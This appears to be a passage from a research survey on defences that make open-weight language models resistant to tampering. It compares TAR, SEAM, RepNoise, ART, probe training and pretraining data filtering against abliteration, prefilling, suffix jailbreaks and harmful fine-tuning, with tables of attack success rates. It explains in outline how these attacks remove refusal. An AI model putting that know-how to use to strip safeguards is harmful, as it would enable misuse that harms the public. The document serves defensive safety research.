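With a fixed probe, the model's activations crossed the boundary between harmful and harmless, but its answers stayed harmful. The team therefore refitted the probe after every update to track the changing activations. They also tried a detector with 16 probes, any of which could flag a token as harmful.

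The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers but explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. For example, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas when asked how to make a bomb. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were partly gibberish.

Abliteration had little effect on these models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed their average harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas it raised the standard Llama model's from 0.09 to 0.76. However, the abliteration program searched for the edit that left the fewest refusals, and these models hardly refused to begin with. New probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text in the models' activations, so an attacker who looked for whatever makes the models give harmless answers might do better.

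The models trained with 16 probes also resisted jailbreaks. In the Llama version, harmfulness was 0.07 under both suffix and prefilling attacks, compared with 0.34 and 0.72 respectively for the abliterated model it came from. As with recovery examples, the suffix search looked for text that would make the model start by agreeing. These models may well agree and then change the subject, which would defeat this attack without showing that they can withstand one designed for them. The team warns that the tests were not adapted to the defence.

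Fine-tuning completely removed the protection, even when the training data was harmless. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model defended with 16 probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model's score only rose from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, all the models scored between 0.66 and 0.87. The defended model was therefore far more vulnerable to harmless fine-tuning than the standard one, although it resisted abliteration far better.

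That contrast is hard to reconcile with a single shared weakness, but it may partly reflect the choice of starting model. The defence was a small addition to a model that had already lost its refusal direction, and the team suggests that further training may have overridden that addition. The defence might last longer if it were trained into a model with intact refusal.

### Temporary jailbreaking during fine-tuning

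*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, which can make a model harmful. Before training on that data, the company attaches a removable module that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It then trains a separate module on the customer's data and removes the first one.

This works because tokens to which a model already assigns high probability produce only small gradients. The temporary module makes harmful openings likely, so training does little to teach the customer's module compliance, but that module can still learn the customer's task. Measurements on Llama-3-8B fit this explanation. When the model was temporarily jailbroken, the part of the gradient that would reduce safety was close to zero, while gradients for mathematics problems stayed about as large as before.

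The full method adds a third module. The company trains it in advance to restore refusal while the temporary jailbreak is active, and merges it with the customer's module afterwards. In the main test, the customer's data had 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Temporary jailbreak only | 18.0% | 75.4% |
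| Refusal module only | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Full method | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The refusal module alone made the model almost as safe as the full method did. The temporary jailbreak alone also prevented most of the damage, and it improved accuracy. When all the customer's data was harmful, 8.8% of the model's answers were harmful with the full method, compared with 81.0% without a defence.

The temporary jailbreak is produced by harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that one round of such training can absorb the effect of another. It is not evidence that jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning share a mechanism. Temporarily abliterating the model would be more informative. If harmful fine-tuning then left the refusal mechanism intact, abliteration and harmful fine-tuning would probably act on much the same thing.

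Like the constraint on opening tokens, this protection works only while the company controls the training. Ham and colleagues did not test the finished models against jailbreaks or abliteration in their main experiments.

### How far protection carried over

The table rates each defence by comparing it with an undefended model in the same study. "Protected" means the defence removed about 70% or more of the attack's effect in the main tests, and "unprotected" means it removed less than a quarter. "Partly protected" covers results in between and results that varied widely between models or tests. "Untested" means the main experiments did not include the attack.

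| Defence | Prefilling | Other jailbreaks | Abliteration | Harmless fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Protected | Partly protected | Unprotected | Protected | Partly protected |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | Untested | Partly protected | Protected | Untested | Untested |
| Random removal of the direction, with harmful openings | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Untested | Untested |
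| Safety pretraining, all measures | Untested | Untested | Partly protected | Untested | Untested |
| Training against 16 probes | Protected | Protected (suffixes only) | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Temporary jailbreak with refusal module | Untested | Untested | Untested | Protected | Protected |

The most important missing results are for harmful fine-tuning against the two defences that remove the refusal direction during training. These defences act directly on the refusal direction, which is central to the strong hypothesis, and they protect against both abliteration and many jailbreak prompts. If they also protected against harmful fine-tuning, the case for a common cause would be much stronger. *HARC*, which strengthened the same signal in another way, lost its protection after fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, but that is only indirect evidence about these two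 defences. The studies of safety pretraining and temporary jailbreaking each tested only one of the three attacks, so the table can't show whether protection carries over to the others.

Most of the attacks were also not adaptive, meaning nobody redesigned them to exploit the particular defence. Such tests overstate robustness, and even a small change to an attack can alter the result. Xie and colleagues tested circuit breakers, an existing defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it processes harmful content. In Llama-3-8B, removing a refusal direction calculated from the defended model succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but using the original model's direction instead raised the success rate to 48.0%. Testing only the first direction would have made the model look almost immune to abliteration.

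A better attack could therefore change some "protected" entries to "partly protected" or "unprotected", but it could not make an unprotected model safe. Recovery examples failed against abliteration, and probe training failed against fine-tuning. These failures are thus more certain than the successes, and both count against the strong hypothesis.

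## Defences against harmful fine-tuning, tested on other attacks

Most research on tamper resistance starts from harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker who has the model's weights trains them on harmful examples. The defence has to make that training fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker has a limited computing budget, because someone with unlimited computing could train a new model without safeguards. They consider only attackers who fine-tune the model, and explicitly exclude jailbreak prompts.

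Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, state the aim mathematically. Let g(θₜ) be the harmfulness of a model after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level the developer will accept. The developer looks for starting weights θ₀ that maximise

the smallest t for which g(θₜ) > φ.

The defended model must also keep its abilities, resist harmful examples that the developer hasn't seen, and remain trainable on harmless data. Without the last condition, a model that nobody could train for any purpose would count as a success.

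Abliteration takes no training steps, so a model could score perfectly on this measure and still lose its refusals to a single edit.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), simulates the attack while the developer is still training the model. If θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for the change that a simulated attack makes to them, training minimises

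λ₁ · average of L(θ + Δ) + λ₂ R(θ).

L is low when the attacked model is still safe. R keeps the unattacked model useful by penalising poor predictions on harmless text and any change in the activations that this text produces. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, then measures L and computes its gradient on that copy. Tracing the gradient back through every step of the simulated attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats Δ as a constant and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original weights.

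How well the defence works depends heavily on the choice of L. For hazardous knowledge, the team first tried maximising the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make this loss spike during the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell again. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. For refusal, L is a preference loss that favours refusals over harmful answers.

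TAR protected knowledge much better than it protected refusal. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Averaged across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model scored 35.2%, while the model protected by the next-best method scored 61.3%. In the refusal experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model in five ways and then gave it a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary chat model. TAR also made the models worse at other tasks. The biology version's score on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

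The refusal experiment also included circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts a model's activations on harmful content. The model with this defence resisted jailbreaks before fine-tuning, but afterwards the prompts succeeded against it 84.8% of the time, more often than against the ordinary model.

### Making harmful training destructive

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, aims to make harmful training ruin the model. Let a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. One step of harmful training changes the weights by −ηa, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary answers by

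−η (a·b).

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, a·b is negative and the ordinary loss goes up. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (−2, 1), then a·b = −2, and a step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.02. Over hundreds of such steps, the attacker's model becomes less and less able to answer anything.

SEAM's full training loss is

−log H(θ) + αU(θ) + β cos(a, b),

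where H is the loss on harmful answers, U is the loss on refusals of the same requests, and α and β are weights. The last term sets the trap. The first makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps and each one does more damage. The middle term preserves refusal and, according to the team's tests, general ability as well.

In one experiment on Llama-2-7B, the team trained the SEAM defence on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from other categories. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 77.5% and barely changed its average score on general tests. After the same attack, the SEAM model's harmfulness score was 0.0%, but its general score had fallen from 50.9% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

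SEAM could also resist an attack without destroying the model. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest ordinary, the harmfulness score was 76.6% without the defence and 9.5% with it, and both models kept their general abilities. The team tried a few attacks designed to get around the defence, but left open whether an attacker could teach the model one harmful task while deliberately protecting its other abilities.

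The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Abliteration doesn't use that gradient, so there is no obvious reason it would set off the trap.

### RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster

Three other defences also train a model before release to resist harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues) pushes the model's activations for harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less to build on. Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) disturbs the model's representations during safety training so that its refusals can withstand the shifts that fine-tuning causes. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step would improve its harmful answers.

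RepNoise is the only one of the three whose developers report testing it on jailbreaks. On 64 harmful requests, adversarial suffixes succeeded 11% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 5% against the defended version, a difference that could be due to chance. The other prompts they tried never worked on either model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that their method does not affect safety against jailbreaks. That is reasonable, but the original model resisted these prompts so well that the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

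RepNoise was also fragile against fine-tuning itself. After the largest attack in the main experiment, harmfulness was 0.12 with RepNoise and 0.73 without it. When the team repeated the defence with two other random seeds, the same attack produced scores of 0.75 and 0.77. An attack using harmful questions from a different collection also succeeded, scoring 0.74. This is a serious limitation because developers can't expect attackers to use the same data they did.

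### Abliterating models that resist fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, question whether an attacker has to train the model. If the model already has harmful knowledge from pretraining, removing its refusals is enough. They applied the defences SEAM and TAR to several small models, then attacked the models with abliteration and a generic prefilled opening to the response.

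In Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration succeeded on 85% of requests from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions, when the model had no added defence. The rate was 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. On AdvBench, the corresponding rates were 97%, 96% and 62%. The prefilled opening raised success much less, by at most nine percentage points on any of the three test sets, though the team did not try to optimise it.

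Results differed on a small Qwen model, where SEAM cut the success rate of abliteration from 70% to 16% but did not make prefilling less successful (27% without SEAM, 34% with it). This fits the earlier evidence from Llama-3-8B that abliteration and prefilling disrupt different steps.

The team then designed a defence against abliteration. Abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, has the same structure as TAR but simulates a different attack. The developer repeatedly calculates refusal directions, removes the one whose loss makes harmful answers most likely, and measures the edited model. If θ′ stands for the edited weights, the loss is roughly

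−log H(θ′) + γR(θ),

where H is again the loss on harmful answers, R is the loss on harmless ones and γ sets the balance. As in TAR, the gradient comes from the edited copy and the update goes to the original. ART differs from refusal feature adversarial training in that it doesn't teach the model to refuse without its usual signal. It only makes harmful answers less likely when that signal is missing.

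In Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% and of prefilling from 20% to 5%. It also increased the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

The most useful experiment compares several defences on Llama-3.1-8B. In the fine-tuning attack, a tenth of the training examples were harmful. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
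|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Booster reduced the success of fine-tuning only to 71.8%.

### Why the separation is partial

ART cut the success of abliteration by 34 points but did not change that of fine-tuning, which suggests that the two attacks do not exploit the same weakness. The weaknesses do not seem completely independent, though, because defences against fine-tuning also made abliteration less successful. TAR lowered the success of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of abliteration by 16, and Vaccine lowered both by about 20.

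The weak hypothesis can account for this pattern. Abliteration removes one signal, and ART prepares the model for its loss. Fine-tuning can change any step that leads to refusal, so it can make harmful answers likely again in other ways. TAR and Vaccine prepare the model for a wider range of changes, and abliteration may be similar enough to some of them for part of the protection to carry over. The connection is fairly direct for Vaccine, which, like abliteration, disturbs the model's internal representations.

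A general loss of ability could also explain TAR's effect on abliteration. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. A model that has lost that much ability will probably give worse harmful answers under any attack, whether or not the attacks have anything in common. SEAM reduced the score only to 63.0%. The team didn't report this score for Vaccine, so it's unclear whether lost ability also explains Vaccine's roughly equal effect on the two attacks.

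SEAM's results are weak evidence about whether protection against fine-tuning carries over to abliteration. SEAM did almost nothing against the fine-tuning attack it was meant to stop, so it may have failed against abliteration only because this version was a poor defence. Wang and colleagues had found strong protection even when a larger share of the attacker's data was harmful, but they tested a different model and took the defence's training data and the attack's data from the same collection. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different collection, at least in their first experiments. RepNoise failed after a similar change of data, so the change may explain why SEAM did so much worse.

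### How far to trust the abliteration figures

The two columns of the table aren't directly comparable. For fine-tuning, the team trained each model once with a fixed procedure. For abliteration, their standard method was to try 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion-weight model and count a request as answered if any version produced a harmful answer. This can make a weak attack look strong. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on

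1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62%

of requests. The real versions aren't independent, but the example shows how much the number of attempts matters. The models without abliteration got only one attempt.

Kuo and colleagues also report results for fewer attempts, which differ clearly between the defences. Against SEAM, a single version chosen in advance using other requests succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 73% for all 96 versions together. Against TAR, a single version succeeded on only 6%, hardly more than the 5% with no attack. Nearly all of the 26% success rate for the 96 versions against TAR came from different versions working on different requests. An attacker could exploit that by running many edited models, but wouldn't get one model that complies with most requests. On HarmBench, another test set, a single version succeeded against TAR on 40% of requests.

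A bigger problem is that TAR's results vary so much. Abliteration of the TAR model succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in the first comparison and on 83% in the comparison of defences. The second comparison used a different model to judge the answers and a different set of BeaverTails questions. These changes probably explain some of the difference, since the rate also rose from 85% to 99% for the undefended model and from 73% to 98% for SEAM. But TAR's rate rose much more, by 57 points, which suggests that the two TAR models weren't equally well protected. On HarmBench, the paper gives success rates of both 33% and 77% for abliteration of the 8-billion-weight TAR model.

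The estimated overlap between the two attacks depends on which figures are right. If TAR reduces the success rate of abliteration from 85% to 26%, it protects against abliteration better than ART does, and most of its protection carries over. If it reduces the rate only from 99% to 83%, much less of its protection carries over. The finding that ART had no effect on fine-tuning doesn't depend on which figures are right, because it doesn't use an abliteration score.

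### TamperBench's stronger attacks

A defence that withstands one fixed training procedure may fail against a slightly different one. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to test for this. They tried 40 configurations for almost every combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit matters for defences such as SEAM, because an attacker gains little from a compliant model that can no longer answer questions.

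They applied nine attacks, none of them abliteration, to 21 open models. Two attacks trained the model on harmless text, three on plain harmful examples (one of these in French), and three on harmful examples combined with jailbreak techniques (jailbreak-tuning). The ninth left the weights unchanged and optimised the model's input vectors.

The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning whose prompts give the model a reason to answer that competes with its reasons to refuse. It produced the highest harmfulness in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 on the 0-to-1 scale. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when the attacker trained all the weights and 0.81 when the attacker trained small added modules. The other two kinds of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.79 and 0.76, and French-language training averaged 0.76. The attack on input vectors was comparatively mild in models of 7 to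 8 billion weights. Training on harmless text also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability.

Adding a jailbreak to harmful fine-tuning thus raised scores very little on average. This would be expected if fine-tuning had already disabled whatever the jailbreak exploits, but also if the two attacks exploited different weaknesses, because plain fine-tuning leaves so little room for a higher score.

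The benchmark tests refusal feature adversarial training against fine-tuning, which the main experiments on that defence did not include. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the released Llama-3-8B version. After malicious tampering, it refused harmful requests about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused 10% of them. Circuit breakers and training against disturbances to the activations did no better. Only the model defended with TAR refused noticeably more often, at 38%.

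Refusal feature adversarial training and ART therefore both make a model harder to abliterate without making harmful fine-tuning harder. This is some evidence against the version of the strong hypothesis in which every attack works by suppressing one direction.

A supporter of that hypothesis could reply that a defence is stored in the same weights that the attacker changes, so fine-tuning might first remove the backup that the defence created and then suppress the original signal. If so, the failures show that fine-tuning is a more powerful attack than abliteration, not that it has a different target. This reasonably explains the failures of these two defences, but it doesn't explain why putting the refusal component back failed to restore refusal after supervised fine-tuning in the repair experiments by Kabir and Tiganj and, for Llama, by Lee and colleagues.

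TamperBench also found that defences against fine-tuning performed poorly. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the released TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. TamperBench also built its own versions of seven defences into three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. With Booster and three other defences, the average harmfulness score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

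Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned its settings, Booster reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the strong version of the same attack, every harmfulness score was at least 0.82. TAR's better result in Kuo and colleagues' comparison may likewise depend on their use of a single, fairly mild attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences of this kind may share a limitation when attackers adapt to them.

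The survey also argues that fine-tuning removes refusal so easily because safety training relies on a few localised directions and doesn't reorganise the model deeply. Its evidence includes the work on the refusal direction. If so, refusal would be easy to remove in many ways. But protecting those directions from one attack would not necessarily protect them from the others, as the results for ART show.

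### Treating the attacks as separate threats

These results support treating the three attacks as separate threats, at least when designing defences. TAR simulates training, ART simulates removing a direction, and in Kuo and colleagues' comparison each worked best against the attack it simulated. Combining them worked about as well against each attack as the better of the two did alone. The earlier result for prefilling and abliteration in Llama-3-8B was similar.

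Treating the attacks separately also makes sense because different attackers have different access. A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data still chooses how to train it and can check the result. It doesn't need a defence against abliteration unless someone steals the weights.

Someone who downloads a model can use any of the attacks and will choose the easiest one that works, so the weakest protection matters most for an open model. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison of defences, the more successful of the two attacks worked 99.0% of the time with no defence, 83.0% with TAR, 76.8% with ART and 67.0% with both. The two attacks were scored differently, so these figures are rough, but even with both defences, the attack worked on most requests. A developer who reports only the 43.0% for fine-tuning would mislead readers about how safe the model is to release.

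Tamirisa and colleagues had good reason to study fine-tuning alone, since no earlier defence had survived much of it. But if each kind of attack is studied separately, a model may need several defences, each making it less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests, while an attacker has to find only one gap. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest defending against prompts and tampering together as a next step.

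### Removing knowledge instead of protecting refusal

Kuo and colleagues argue that safe open models will need defences that remove harmful knowledge, because any defence that relies on refusal leaves that knowledge in the model, where some attack can extract it. Without the knowledge, a jailbroken or abliterated model may comply with a harmful request but be unable to give a useful answer. Fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, but the attacker would first have to collect it.

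Removing knowledge from a finished model has proved difficult. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, an established unlearning method reduced Llama-3-8B's score on hazardous biology from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to an average of 64.9%. Che and colleagues also found that tampering recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed from their models. Most of these unlearning methods evidently make knowledge hard to access without erasing it.

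O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from acquiring knowledge of hazardous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered out that subject. Their filter searched each document for terms associated with it. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version, which they applied to the final stage of pretraining, passed those documents to a small classifier that decided which to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

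The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining, including circuit breakers, failed more than ten times sooner. No refusal-based defence in this literature has shown comparable resistance to fine-tuning.

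Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo refusal in a chat model, but an attacker who has to teach a model a subject needs a large amount of accurate text about it. Someone who already has that text may gain less from the model.

However, filtering has been directly shown to work only against fine-tuning. The team didn't put these models through ordinary chat training, so we don't know from this experiment what happens when someone abliterates a filtered model that has learned to refuse. We can safely infer that deleting a direction won't create missing facts, but a more capable model might work out some of them from the general science it still knows. The questions also tested harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one.

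Filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breakers helped against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining them with filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. When the information is in the prompt, the only protection is the model's tendency not to use it, which fine-tuning can remove.

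Many harmful requests don't require rare knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one, and a model that understands insults can produce them. Filtering out everything that makes these answers possible would also make the model much less useful, so developers still have to rely on refusal or on safeguards outside the model for such requests.
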